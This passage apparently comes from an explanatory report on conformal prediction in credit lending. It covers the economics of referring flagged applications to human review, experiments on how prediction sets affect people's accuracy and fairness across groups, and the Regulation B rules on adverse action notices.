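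A margin of caution suits noisy valuations because any one of them may be far off. The scaled interval for a rural home valued at $300,000 starts at $230,000. A bank that lends 80% of the lower figure would offer $184,000 instead of $240,000. This protects the bank, but owners whose homes really are worth $300,000 can borrow less. A wide margin is unnecessary for the new flats, because the bank can subtract $20,000 from each valuation until the developers fix the model.

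More data can reduce the model's own error but not the noise in the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the standard deviation is $30,000 for noise in rural prices and $20,000 for the model's own error. If the two are independent, the total is about $36,000. Four times as many sales might halve the model's error, which would reduce the total to about $32,000. Even unlimited sales data could not bring it below $30,000, so the intervals would shrink by at most 17%.

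For regions where a model fits badly, Sudjianto and Zhang suggest adding interactions between features or building a separate model. Another option is a mixture of experts, which sends each case to the submodel best suited to it. They also warn that a model can learn overly complex patterns from a small segment, so a separate model for a region with few cases may do worse than the original.

### When a referral pays for itself

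Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and flags 2,000 of them. The model's decision would be wrong for 20% of the flagged applications and 4% of the rest. Approving someone who defaults costs $9,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs $1,000 in lost profit. If a quarter of the wrong decisions are approvals, the average wrong decision costs $3,000. A review costs $150.

| Who decides the 2,000 flagged cases | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Cost of review | Total |
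|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 400 | $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 |
| Reviewers who are wrong 14% of the time | 280 | $840,000 | $300,000 | $1,140,000 |
| Reviewers who are wrong 15% of the time | 300 | $900,000 | $300,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Reviewers who are wrong 20% of the time | 400 | $1,200,000 | $300,000 | $1,500,000 |

To break even, review has to lower the error rate by the review cost divided by the cost of an average error, which is 5 percentage points. Reviewers therefore have to reduce the error rate in the flagged region from 20% to below 15% for the bank to gain. If they are no better than the model, the bank spends $300,000 and gains nothing. For the 8,000 other applications, even a perfect reviewer would save only $120 per case, less than the cost of the review, so the flags identify the only cases where review could pay for itself.

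The result also depends on which mistakes the reviewers make. The model's 400 errors include 100 bad loans. If lenient reviewers make only 280 errors but 110 of them are bad loans, those errors cost $1,160,000, and review brings the total to $1,460,000. Delay could also eliminate the bank's $60,000 saving in the 14% case if 60 good applicants went elsewhere while they waited.

Reviewers are most likely to improve on the model's decision when they have information the model lacks. An appraiser can inspect a farmhouse's well, and a loan officer can ask why an applicant's income fell last year. If reviewers see only the features the model used and the uncertainty is mostly noise, they are unlikely to make a better decision. The bank should then use the model's decision and limit its risk by making smaller loans.

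A bank can test its reviewers on past flagged loans without showing them the outcomes. The test needs many loans. If reviewers are wrong on 14 of 100, their true error rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 22%. With the same observed error rate on 1,000 loans, the range would still be about 12% to 16%, which includes the break-even rate. Past loans also leave out applicants the bank rejected.

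The bank also needs to refer the right cases. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty for Credit Scores* sends applicants with both labels in their set to manual underwriting, which would be about 22% of its Taiwanese customers. At the costs above, a lender would normally refuse all of these applicants, because their PDs are well above the break-even PD of 10%. Applicants with PDs close to 10% are the harder decisions, but they get the set {0}, so this rule doesn't refer them. The textbook also refers applicants whose score is just below the cutoff, which catches some of them. A more direct rule would refer an applicant when the plausible range for the PD of similar borrowers extends above and below 10%.

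### Experiments on people who see prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people make better decisions when they see a model's prediction sets. The researchers worked at Layer 6 AI, the AI laboratory of Canada's TD Bank, and at TD Securities, the bank's investment arm. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. None of the tasks involved lending.

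The main trial had 450 participants, 50 for each combination of task and type of help. One group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely labels every time, and the third saw conformal sets with the same stated coverage. The table gives the effect of conformal sets on accuracy as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals.

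| Task | Compared with no help | Compared with three labels every time |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only on the names task. The sets also averaged fewer than three labels, so the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of a shorter list from the benefit of knowing how uncertain the model is. In a follow-up with 150 more people, slightly larger sets for the emotions task reduced accuracy from 59.1% to 56.9%.

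These results only weakly support referring flagged loans. Sets with one label helped people most, and a bank would usually not refer those cases. People without help were also less accurate on cases where the model's sets were large, so the cases a bank flags may be hard for its reviewers too. On the emotions and names tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people who saw its sets, and it was right 67.2% of the time on emotions.

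A prediction set can help even less with a yes/no decision. A shortlist of two emotions out of ten rules out eight, but {0, 1} rules out nothing. A loan officer also can't tell from it whether the PD is 30% or 70%. Hullman and colleagues argue more generally that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined. A bank should therefore show reviewers the PD and the features that make the case unusual, and test whether the set also helps them.

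### When the help is unequal

Prediction sets can raise average accuracy but improve it much more for some groups than for others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, also from Layer 6 AI and TD Securities, tested this with 600 participants, who gave 30,000 answers. Participants judged people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or their emotions from recorded speech. The groups were defined by age for the photographs and by gender for the biographies and recordings.

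Participants saw no sets, ordinary conformal sets, sets calibrated separately for each group to equalize coverage, or sets from a method that fixes only the average size across all cases. For each group, the odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer with sets divided by the odds without them. The table shows the largest odds ratio divided by the smallest, so 1 means that the sets helped every group equally.

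| Task | Ordinary conformal sets | Equal-coverage sets | Fixed average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| Speech | 1.01 | 1.28 | 1.02 |

Compared with ordinary sets, equal-coverage sets widened the differences between groups in all three tasks. For photographs, they raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for younger people and lowered them by 9% for older people. The 9% fall was not statistically significant by itself, but the agreement across tasks is stronger evidence than any one group's result.

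Cresswell and colleagues explain the pattern by set size. To raise coverage for a group that the model predicts poorly, the bank has to add labels to that group's sets, while sets for easier groups can shrink. People answer more accurately with small sets, so the easier groups benefit more. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equal average set sizes, but equal sizes don't guarantee equal benefit. The fixed-average method's sets for men's and women's biographies differed by only 0.01 labels on average, yet the method produced the largest disparity in that task.

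No one appears to have repeated the comparison with new human participants, but *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with language models in place of people. Equal-coverage sets again produced larger disparities in all three tasks, but the increases were very different in size from those among people. For biographies, the largest advantage of one group over another rose from 6.9% to 8.1% with language models and from 12% to 33% with people. For speech, it rose from 11% to 79% with language models and from 1% to 28% with people.

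Liu and colleagues also tested a task closer to banking, predicting people's income brackets, with race as the group. They compared five conformal methods on each of the four tasks. Methods with more equal coverage tended to produce less equal benefits, while methods with more equal set sizes tended to produce more equal benefits. This is useful support, but each trend rests on only five methods, and it is not an independent replication because the team shares two authors with the human trial.

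### Applicants with short credit histories

People who have borrowed little are an obvious group for a lender to check. Sudjianto and Zhang give borrowers with thin credit histories and low scores as an example of a cluster where a model might have high error rates, though they don't report data on it. The usual yes/no set depends only on the PD, so a short history doesn't lead to a flag by itself. But a method that measures how much training data the model had on similar borrowers might flag these applicants.

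Suppose 1,500 of the lender's 10,000 applicants have short histories, and 900 of them are among the 2,000 flagged cases. The lender then flags 60% of applicants with short histories but only 13% of everyone else. This difference of 47 percentage points is the deferral gap, a measure that another researcher proposed in 2025 and that Liu and colleagues describe. If a review takes ten days, most applicants with short histories have to wait that long, and some may lose a home they wanted to buy.

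Refusing the flagged applicants would do more harm than delaying them. If 85% of the 900 would have repaid, refusing them all automatically would turn away 765 good borrowers. The lender would also get no repayment data from them, so the region would stay flagged. Small initial loans would let the lender learn about these borrowers while limiting its losses. Rent payments or bank-account records might also provide information missing from a credit report.

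### Equal coverage or equal set size?

The argument for equal coverage is that a stated 90% should mean 90% for every group, so that loan officers don't underestimate the risk for some groups. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty for Credit Scores* recommends calibrating by group for fair-lending reviews because it makes differences in coverage between groups easy to audit.

The argument for equal set size is that reviewers and applicants feel the effects of set size more directly than the effects of coverage. When the only labels are yes and no and no set is empty, the average set size is 1 plus the share of applicants whose set contains both labels. If the lender refers exactly those applicants, equal average set sizes mean equal referral rates. In the example, the average size would be 1.60 for applicants with short histories and 1.13 for the rest.

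Forcing prediction sets to be the same size in every region can also hide real uncertainty, as the constant margin of $52,000 did for the rural homes. For validation, a bank should therefore aim for reliable coverage in each region and let the sizes differ. To judge fairness, it should compare what happens to applicants in each group, including wrong refusals, delays and loan terms.

*Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that group averages also need careful interpretation. In this invented example, the lender flags group B more often overall but less often at every length of credit history.

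| Group | Applicants with short histories | Flagged, long history | Flagged, short history | Flagged overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% | 52% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 50% | 34% |

Gao and colleagues reweight the cases so that both groups have the same mix of profiles. Each case's weight is the chance that someone with the same profile belongs to the other group. If A and B are the same size and the profile includes only history length, 36% of each reweighted group has a short history, and the flagged shares become 26% for A and 24% for B. The difference in history length therefore explains why the lender flags B more often, but people in B still face more delays.

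Similarly, groups can have equal coverage overall but uneven coverage within each group. Gao and colleagues' own calibration method shifts coverage between the groups within each finer category, such as an occupation, while keeping each group's overall coverage guarantee.

An American lender must also consider the law before using these corrections. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race, sex and certain other characteristics, so separate thresholds by race could be unlawful. A neutral policy with unjustified unequal effects used to be a possible violation of Regulation B, which implements the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this "effects test" effective July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

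The change may not last, and states may also step in, so a lender should keep measuring how its referrals affect different groups. Two organizations sued over the change on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill to strengthen enforcement against discrimination in lending and housing.

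### What a lender must tell a declined applicant

A lender can't explain a refusal by saying that its model was uncertain. Regulation B requires specific reasons, and telling applicants that they didn't reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the regulation's text as quoted in the forum thread *reg b adverse action*. The lender can either state the reasons in its written notice or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The lender then has 30 days to answer a request.

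In 2022, the CFPB said in a circular that these duties also apply to decisions based on complex algorithms. It withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same kind of notice (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty for Credit Scores* still cites the 2022 circular as if it were in force. The textbook is still right that a set with both labels can't replace a reason, because the requirement to give reasons comes from the regulation.

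The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, explains where the reasons must come from:

- If the scoring system alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that it actually scored.
- If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a reviewer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the review.
- If the score falls in a "gray band" and a reviewer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both.

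A flagged application that goes to a person before the lender decides closely resembles the gray-band case, so the lender should record the main factors from both the model and the reviewer. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help.

If the lender refuses someone because the prediction interval is wide, the features that made it wide have probably become part of the decision. Telling the applicant only that the interval was wide would explain very little. If one of those features, such as length of credit history, was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to name it, even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear. The lender doesn't have to explain how it counted against the applicant.

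A lender that refers a case to a reviewer must also notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. If the reviewer needs more documents, the lender can send a notice of incompleteness, but it can't refuse the application as "incomplete" if it already had enough information to decide. If the applicant never responds, the lender has met its duties for that notice and may give no further explanation, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The lender should therefore track how many people in each group drop out after a request for documents, because counting only refusals would miss them.
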